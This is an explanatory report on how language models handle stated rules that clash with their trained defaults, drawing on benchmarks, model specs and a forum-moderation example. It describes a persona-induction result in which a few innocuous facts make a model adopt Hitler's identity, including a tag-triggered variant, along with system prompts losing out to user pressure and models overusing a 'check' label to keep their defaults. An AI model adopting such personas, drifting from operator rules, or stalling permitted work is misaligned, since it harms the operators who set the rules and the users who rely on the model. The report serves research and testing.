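Post-training also gives models habits of style and correctness, such as using lists and getting answers right. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models with instructions that contradict these habits. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into eight types. Some ask for code without comments, advice without lists or paragraph breaks, or text with a set number of spelling mistakes. Other language models graded the responses and agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

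On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 75.7%, followed by o3-mini at 74.7% and GPT-5 at 73.7%. A version of Qwen3-30B that does not reason before it answers scored lowest, at 30.4%. The larger Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% in its reasoning version and 40.3% in its non-reasoning one.

These totals combine different abilities. For example, one type of question tests whether the model points out an error without being told to look for one, which doesn't require following a stated rule. The table shows three types that are closer to this section's topic.

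| Model (English questions) | Answer from a false passage | Give wrong answers on purpose | Altered version of a familiar problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.1% | 78.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5 | 76.5% | 75.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 85.2% | 90.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 68.5% | 58.4% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-reasoning | 51.9% | 21.9% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61.7% | 0.0% | 39.0% |

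In the first type of task, a passage might state that H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the model must name the author the passage gives. The second type gives the model some easy questions and tells it to get only a certain number right. This is close to a flipped-label task with the rule spelled out, and the models' results varied enormously. DeepSeek-V3.1 never succeeded in English but succeeded 26% of the time in Chinese, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean a model can't do the task.

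In the third type, models revert to the familiar version of a problem. One question describes two friends who run at different speeds to the end of a 400-metre path, and asks how far each ran. Both ran 400 metres, but the speeds make the question look as if it needs a calculation. Another gives a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms among many other details, then asks for its weight. Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning on, worked through the equations of motion and answered about 91 kilograms.

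Reasoning did not reliably fix this mistake. It lowered Qwen3-235B's score on altered problems by about six points in English and raised it by about six in Chinese. A model that has already mistaken the question for a familiar one may just reason for longer about the wrong problem. These questions show a model misreading what the prompt asks for, which could also happen when a rule resembles a better-known one, but they don't include a stated rule that conflicts with the default.

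Most models could produce the unconventional response at least occasionally. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tested scored around 90% or higher. A model can score this high without succeeding often, since one that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32. The results suggest that the habits make the unconventional response less likely without ruling it out.

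### Stated social norms

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the operator's situation. It tests models on 2,633 short descriptions of social situations, based on etiquette in 75 countries. The model has to decide whether someone's behavior was acceptable, unacceptable or neutral, meaning the relevant norm does not settle the matter.

The researchers leave the country out of every description and supply the cultural information separately, at different levels of detail. For a guest who eats with her left hand, the prompt might name only India, add a general value such as hygiene, or state the rule against eating with the left hand.

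The best models scored below 82% when the rule was stated and below 60% when they were given only a value and a country. People scored above 95% and above 90% respectively. Stating the rule therefore helped the models a great deal, but they still fell short of people. They were also better at recognising acceptable behaviour than unacceptable behaviour. Rao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a tendency to agree. On the operator's site, that tendency could lead a model to leave up posts that the rule forbids.

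Some of these norms plausibly conflict with a model's defaults. Under one rule from Egypt, guests should leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation. In the matching situation, Michael eats everything to show how much he enjoyed the meal, and the right answer is that this was not acceptable. Like the thank-you note, his behaviour is well meant but breaks a local rule.

The neutral cases test whether a model recognizes when a rule doesn't apply, which the operator also needs. In one, the rule is that it's fine to compliment the food whether or not you like it, and Alex offers part of his meal to an unexpected guest. Most people would approve of his generosity, but the rule doesn't cover it, so the right answer is "neutral". Models had particular trouble with situations that broke a norm or fell outside it. A model that judged actions by their general kindness instead of by the rule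 would make both kinds of mistake.

However, we can't tell from this test how many of the errors came from such defaults. Rao and colleagues chose norms to represent different cultures, and many of those norms match the answer a model would give anyway. Telling "unacceptable" from "neutral" is also difficult in itself. Results improved with larger models and better post-training, but more for English-speaking and European norms than for African and Islamic ones. This could be because defaults are harder to override with unfamiliar norms, or only because models have less information about the situations.

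Researchers could separate these explanations with the existing questions. They could first ask a model about each situation without any cultural information, then group the questions by whether its answer agreed with the local rule. If the model followed stated rules much less often where it had originally disagreed, that difference would estimate the default's influence better than the model's overall score does.

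### Formal, linguistic and social rules compared

The scores for different kinds of rule can't be ranked against one another because guessing produces a different score on each test. A model that guesses gets half of the Redefine questions right, about a third of the etiquette questions if the three answers are equally common, and hardly any of the programs. Only the programming experiment tested the usual rule, a contrary rule and an equivalent rule with unfamiliar symbols, so it provides the best evidence that a default can override a rule the model has read and understood.

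The evidence for a strong default is older or less complete for redefined words and symbols. Among models released by 2023, larger ones are well documented to do worse, but a single worked example changed this trend. Results also vary widely between the habits tested in *Inverse IFEval*. Claude 4 Opus scored above 90% on deliberate mistakes and below 30% on flawed questions. Models probably have no general ability to set defaults aside that one score could measure.

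The evidence on social rules is the most relevant here but also the thinnest. Models make mistakes with stated norms, but nobody seems to have compared how they handle a contrary norm and an equally difficult conventional one. Etiquette also seldom involves possible harm, so these results are weak evidence about rules that might trigger a refusal.

The newest models in these tests include Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the results may not hold for current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on short programs, which suggests that newer models may have little trouble with simple formal rules, but its results on long programs are a reason not to assume the same for complicated rules.

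### When the stated rule becomes the default

A rule in the prompt can become hard to overturn. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) tested this with rock, paper, scissors in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*. In each round, a model chose Sam or Alex as its opponent. For the first 40 rounds, the better choice, for example Sam, gave the model a 70% chance of winning, 15% of tying and 15% of losing. The researchers then reversed the odds for another 40 rounds, making Alex the better choice.

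Some prompts included a rule about the opponents, such as "Sam is not very good at this game". The rule was accurate at first but wrong after the reversal. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, each with and without extended reasoning.

All four models adapted less well to the change when given the rule. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adapted more. Extended reasoning had limited effects, which differed between models.

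Bayes' rule shows how unreasonable near-complete rigidity is here. If the model has a 15% chance of beating Sam after the reversal and a 70% chance of losing to him, each loss multiplies the odds that things have changed by 0.70 / 0.15, or about 4.7, and each win divides them by the same amount. Even a player who started at 999 to 1 against a change should, on average, favour it after about nine rounds against Sam, and the models had 40.

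Kossen and colleagues saw the reverse when they told models that the labels were flipped. Those instructions had little effect once the prompt contained many examples. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Kossen and colleagues used models from 2023 that had no training on human feedback, whereas the newer models have had extensive training in following instructions. The rule about Sam also matched the first 40 results before it failed, which may have made the models more likely to follow it.

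Holding on to a stated rule is often the right response. If an operator writes that posts must add information and one past decision contradicts this, the decision is more likely than the rule to be a mistake. The game was different because its rule described a fact about Sam, the only aim was to win, and the results kept showing that the fact had changed. A prompt that contains both a rule and a record of decisions may not make clear which should prevail. These four models differed in how far they let the evidence correct the rule.

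## What does this imply for teaching a model the rules of one deployment?

The operator of the question-and-answer site can state the rule and also show past decisions. The prompt might explain that posts must add information, that readers can already thank each other by voting, and that moderators have checked every example. It should also specify which to follow if the rule and an example disagree, for instance the written rule. None of the experiments described so far tested this combination on a social rule, but their results make it reasonable to try. The explanation is meant to shift the model's prior, and the assurance about moderators is meant to increase how much it relies on the labels.

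The rest of the procedure also mixes tested advice with inference, and most of the tests used ordinary classification tasks.

### Measuring the default

The operator should first have the model judge several hundred past posts individually, without a rule or examples, using the label words planned for the final prompt. Comparing its answers with the moderators' decisions shows where the model's default differs from the rule. Good evidence supports this step. Without such a baseline, the base Llama model's hate-speech score in Krishna Kumar's tests would look like an override.

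The posts on which the model and the moderators disagree are the most useful ones the operator has, but they also contain most of the moderators' mistakes. Suppose the rule and the model's default conflict on 100 of 1,000 posts, and moderators mislabel 5% of all posts. They will correctly label 95 of the 100 real conflicts, but they will also mislabel 45 of the other 900 posts, which will then look like conflicts. Nearly a third of the 140 apparent conflicts are therefore mistakes, so a second moderator should check all 140 before any become examples or test cases.

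### Choosing the label words

The label "violation" suggests that someone has misbehaved, which doesn't fit a thank-you note. The site could use "remove" and "keep" instead. It could also use "adds information" and "adds nothing", and have its own software delete the posts in the second group. The model then only has to describe the post, which it can do without criticizing its author.

The evidence for this step comes from film reviews. The medium-sized models that Wei and colleagues tested on them did much better with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones. Nobody seems to have compared "violation" with "adds nothing" as labels for a rule of conduct, but the operator can cheaply test both on the same posts. Meaningless labels such as "foo" are a worse choice here because they omit a useful hint about the rule.

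### Choosing the examples

An example is useful if it makes a rival explanation of the labels less likely. The insult described earlier makes it less likely that the labels are simply swapped, and the polite but useful post makes it less likely that the rule bans the word "thanks". Pairs of similar posts can rule out such explanations more systematically. "This is wrong" and "This is wrong, line 3 fails" are equally curt, but only the second adds information. Several such pairs, some curt and some friendly, make it harder for a model to label posts correctly by tone alone.

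Writing the pairs can also expose gaps in the rule. For example, "You idiot, line 3 fails" both adds information and insults someone, so the operator has to decide how the rule should treat it before a model can learn the answer.

OpenAI chooses examples in a similar way for its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), most of the examples pair a compliant response with a non-compliant one, often on a hard prompt near the boundary of a rule, and the company keeps their number fairly small. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many examples in the newest version have "overdetermined answers", so they fail to teach the difficult cases. A moderation prompt full of insults has the same weakness, because the insults violate both the usual standard and the site's rule.

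The experiments don't establish a single number of examples that is enough. The operator could start with eight and keep doubling until accuracy on the conflicting posts has stopped rising for more than one step, since learning curves can start slowly. The earlier advice to mix removed and kept posts has better support than this procedure.

### How a score of 90% can hide a complete failure

If the rule and the default agree on 90% of posts, a model that ignores the rule entirely can still score 90%. Let d be the share of posts on which they conflict, a the model's accuracy on the ordinary posts and c its accuracy on the conflicting ones. Then:

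overall accuracy = (1 − d) × a + d × c

The table shows three invented models, with d at 10%.

| Model | Ordinary posts | Conflicting posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Follows the rule half the time | 93% | 50% | 88.7% |
| Usually follows the rule | 93% | 90% | 92.7% |

The second model has partly learned the rule, but it has lower overall accuracy than the model that has learned nothing. The third is far better than the first at the job the operator cares about, but its overall accuracy is less than three points higher. An operator who compared prompts by overall accuracy might easily pick the wrong one.

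A random sample contains too few conflicting posts to measure accuracy on them precisely. Among 200 random posts, about 20 will be conflicts, and a score near 50% on 20 posts has a margin of error of about 22 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 100 conflicting posts, found either by sampling about 1,000 posts at random or by searching for conflicts deliberately. The formula can then weight the scores on conflicting and other posts by how often each kind appears on the site.

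The precautions described earlier apply here too: testing the model on posts with new wording, scoring newly forbidden, newly permitted and unaffected posts separately, and counting refusals on their own. Without separate scores, the operator might not notice that a model that removes every thank-you note has also started removing friendly posts that contain an answer.

### Checking confidence

An average can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident in every answer, gets all the ordinary posts right and gets half of the conflicting ones right. If its overall accuracy is 95%, it looks perfectly calibrated, but it is overconfident by 45 percentage points on the conflicting posts. If the site sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer, the reviewer will see none of these errors.

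Kossen and colleagues found low confidence with flipped labels, and Sorensen and colleagues found overconfidence after instruction tuning, so the operator should compare confidence with accuracy on the conflicting posts alone.

If a service does not provide the model's probabilities, the operator can have the model judge each post ten times, with the examples in a different order each time, and count how often the answer changes. This count is a rough substitute for the probabilities, but it also shows which answers depend on the order of the examples.

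If the model still fails, turning on reasoning may help, although reasoning has also made biased examples more effective. An operator who can train the model could also use methods such as symbol tuning, Spectrum Tuning and recognition training.

### When examples teach more than the rule

A few examples can change behaviour that they never mention. Berczi, Kim and colleagues showed this in 2026 with a method they call in-context weird generalisation. They gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music. Each was true and harmless alone, and none named him. They then asked the model who it was. They also asked unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score those answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

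After about six facts, the model's answers identified it as Hitler half the time. With about ten, its average alignment score had fallen from about 92 to 53, though on a broader set of 38 questions it fell only from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 also adopted the identity, but even with 32 facts its score fell only to between 70 and 80.

Examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names caused essentially no change of persona, even with 90 of them. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples change the persona only if they point to a coherent character that the model already learned well in pretraining.

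These results are only a warning, because a moderation log differs from a biography. Still, a long list of curt removals could evoke a familiar character, such as a forum moderator who despises newcomers. This could matter a lot if the model also writes replies to users in the same conversation, but it would matter little if the model only prints a label. The operator can check by asking the model a few unrelated questions, with and without the examples, and comparing the answers.

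The researchers also found that they could contain the effect by putting tags around the facts about Hitler and mixing in an equal number of untagged answers typical of an AI assistant. The model then adopted the persona when the test question had the tags and stayed closer to normal when it did not. Moving the tags to the ordinary answers reversed the pattern. An operator might put moderation examples under their own heading and include some ordinary exchanges outside it, but nobody has tested whether this confines a rule of conduct. Safety checks should use the exact format of the live system, since a check without the tags would have missed most of the problem in this experiment.

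Another part of the experiment measured how well examples work against a trained default. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same facts, then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt to try to restore its alignment. Those answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two fine-tuning passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

One version had learned to adopt the persona only when a tag was present. Contrary examples with the tag cut the persona's share of answers from 60% to zero, while the same kind of examples without the tag raised it to 72%. Contrary examples may therefore have to resemble the cases they are meant to change, which is a reason to use real posts in the site's format.

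### When the user pushes the other way

A model that explains why it removed posts will encounter people who want them restored. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied a similar conflict over ten-turn conversations. They steered an assistant towards one of two values while a second model, playing the user, pushed towards the same value or the opposite one. A reasonable person could rank the values in each pair either way: concern for everyone's welfare against personal power, and personal freedom against security.

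The three assistants were Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Without steering, all of them leaned towards welfare and freedom. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, whichever matched this original lean usually prevailed. Effects that looked successful in the first few turns often faded or reversed.

To follow the changes, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activations how strongly it is expressing each value. At turn t, the lean towards value a over value b is:

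Aₜ = zₜ(a) − zₜ(b)

Here z is the probe's score in standard deviations, and the drift over a conversation is A₁₀ − A₁. When the system prompt (the deployer's instructions at the start) favoured power and the user favoured welfare, all three models drifted towards welfare, by 1.30 to 1.53. The user did not cause all of this drift, since Qwen drifted the same way by 0.97 without steering, and the smaller Llama by 0.51. The larger Llama did not drift without steering, so its result is the clearest evidence that the system prompt lost influence.

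Reminders helped some models. In one condition, another model checked each response and inserted a new instruction if the assistant had strayed. In the same conflict over power and welfare, these reminders reduced the drift from 1.44 to 0.71 in the smaller Llama and from 1.53 to 0.50 in the larger one, but barely changed Qwen's. The effect of steering the activations directly reversed less often, but steering in one direction made the conversation break down.

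These figures need some caution because the probe's scores correlated at only about 0.65 with the value labels in its data, and because emphasising a value is a vaguer task than applying a rule about posts. But the results support testing a whole conversation instead of just the first reply. For the site, the simplest precaution is to have the model judge every post in a new conversation, where no one has argued with it yet. If the model also handles appeals, the operator could repeat the rule at each turn and test appeals from polite users as well as rude ones.

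### What developers let deployers change

Developers publish documents describing which of a model's defaults a deployer may change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns each instruction one of five levels of authority.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | Root rules and OpenAI's system messages |
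| Developer | The deployer, plus some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; the deployer can explicitly change the defaults |
| User | The end user, plus some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; deployers and users can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | Weaker defaults in the Spec | Deployers and users, even by implication |

Operators cannot change the first two levels, which mostly forbid things such as helping with catastrophic harm. The defaults below them are adjustable. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

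OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec. The current version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dates from 29 October 2026 and replaces one from 18 August. Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

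The ban on thank-you notes should therefore be well within the operator's rights. It conflicts with ordinary courtesy but doesn't break any fixed limit. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it gives developers broad latitude and expects those who restrict their users too much to do badly in the market.

However, a rule's authority may depend on how the operator conveys it. OpenAI lets implicit cues change a model's tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that under the October version of the Model Spec, preferences a model infers from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. A rule the model has to infer from examples therefore has less authority than one the operator has written down.

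The format of the examples also matters, because under the 2025 version, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. Many prompts present their examples as answers the assistant has already given. The same version allows a model to disregard an instruction that seems to be a mistake, and a rule against gratitude could easily look like one. The operator should therefore state in the developer's message that the examples are real decisions to follow and that the rule is deliberate.

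*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI added a default of following relevant social norms to its Model Spec in October. On this site, the relevant norm might be general politeness, which favors thanking people, or the local custom of voting instead. A sentence in the prompt can specify which one applies.

Anthropic relies less on a ranking. Its *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Anthropic's summary of the document names the company, the operators who build on its service and the end users as Claude's "principals", and describes heuristics for weighing helpfulness to them against other values. The Decoder reports that rigid rules now apply only to "hard constraints". One of these, according to Fortune (2026), is never to give meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack.

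A ban on thank-you notes is nowhere near that limit, so Claude would have to use its judgment. The operator would therefore need to rely more on testing the model than on looking up what it will do. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it.

Both companies warn that their models may not behave as intended, so the fact that a document permits a particular rule is no evidence that a model will follow it.

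Some moderation models are built for this job. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, reads a written policy along with the content it classifies. An average score over many policies would not show whether such a model suits the operator, for the same reason 90% accuracy does not. The hardest test is a policy looser than the model's default, such as one that allows curt corrections. A model that always applies its usual standard could do well on every strict policy and still remove posts this site wants to keep.

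The operator can measure how much a policy affects the model's decisions by having it moderate the same curt posts under two policies, one that forbids rudeness and one that permits it. If the model removes 80% of the posts under the first and 75% under the second, the change in policy has had little effect. Running thank-you notes under a looser and a stricter policy would test whether the stricter one gets the model to remove posts it would normally keep.

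### Should a model resist an unusual rule?

Resistance can protect people, because a model that keeps its default does less damage than one that follows malicious or mistaken labels. Someone might use a handful of labelled cases to teach a model to approve of cruelty, or to reject job applicants from one ethnic group. A tired moderator might also mislabel several posts.

The argument against resistance is that the same few models serve many communities, so if they all hold to one standard of courtesy, a site that wants different manners cannot have them. OpenAI makes a related argument about its own power. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first demanding an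 ethical justification.

This argument is strongest where people can leave. Someone who dislikes a forum's ban on thank-you notes can post elsewhere, but a tenant may have no alternative to a landlord who screens applications with a model. The people affected by a rule also may not have chosen it. Respect for local rules therefore has to depend on what is at stake and whom they could harm.

In principle, a model can refuse harmful rules and still accept unusual ones. OpenAI's levels are meant to separate the two, with fixed limits for serious harm and adjustable defaults for manners. Dierking and colleagues showed that a model can set aside a strong default on request, though only for choices where both sides were reasonable. No experiment described here measured both abilities in the same model. Such an experiment would pair a harmless contrary rule with a harmful rule of similar difficulty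 and test whether a model follows the first and declines the second.

Some kinds of resistance would do badly on that test. If a model resists a rule only because "violation" is the wrong word for a thank-you note, an operator with a harmful rule can get around the resistance by choosing blander labels, just as the honest operator can, so it mostly hinders people who have not thought about their wording.

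Checking each example for harm is not enough either. In the experiment by Berczi and colleagues, each fact about Hitler was innocuous on its own, but the combination caused the damage. A model or a filter would have to assess what the examples teach together.

Mistaken rules are even harder, because a thank-you note that a careless moderator marked for removal looks exactly like one that the site wants removed. The model can't tell them apart by moral judgment alone. It needs information about where the label came from, which the written rule and the second moderator's check provide.

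A model also has options between obeying and resisting. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the October Spec, OpenAI wants its models to point out consequences that people have overlooked, but not to treat a prediction of what a person would decide as that person's decision. A moderation model that can answer only "remove" or "keep" cannot point out such consequences. The operator could add a third label, "check", for posts where the rule seems to give a result nobody intended, and count how often the model uses it on ordinary thank-you notes. If the model labels most of them "check", the label has become another way for it to keep its default.
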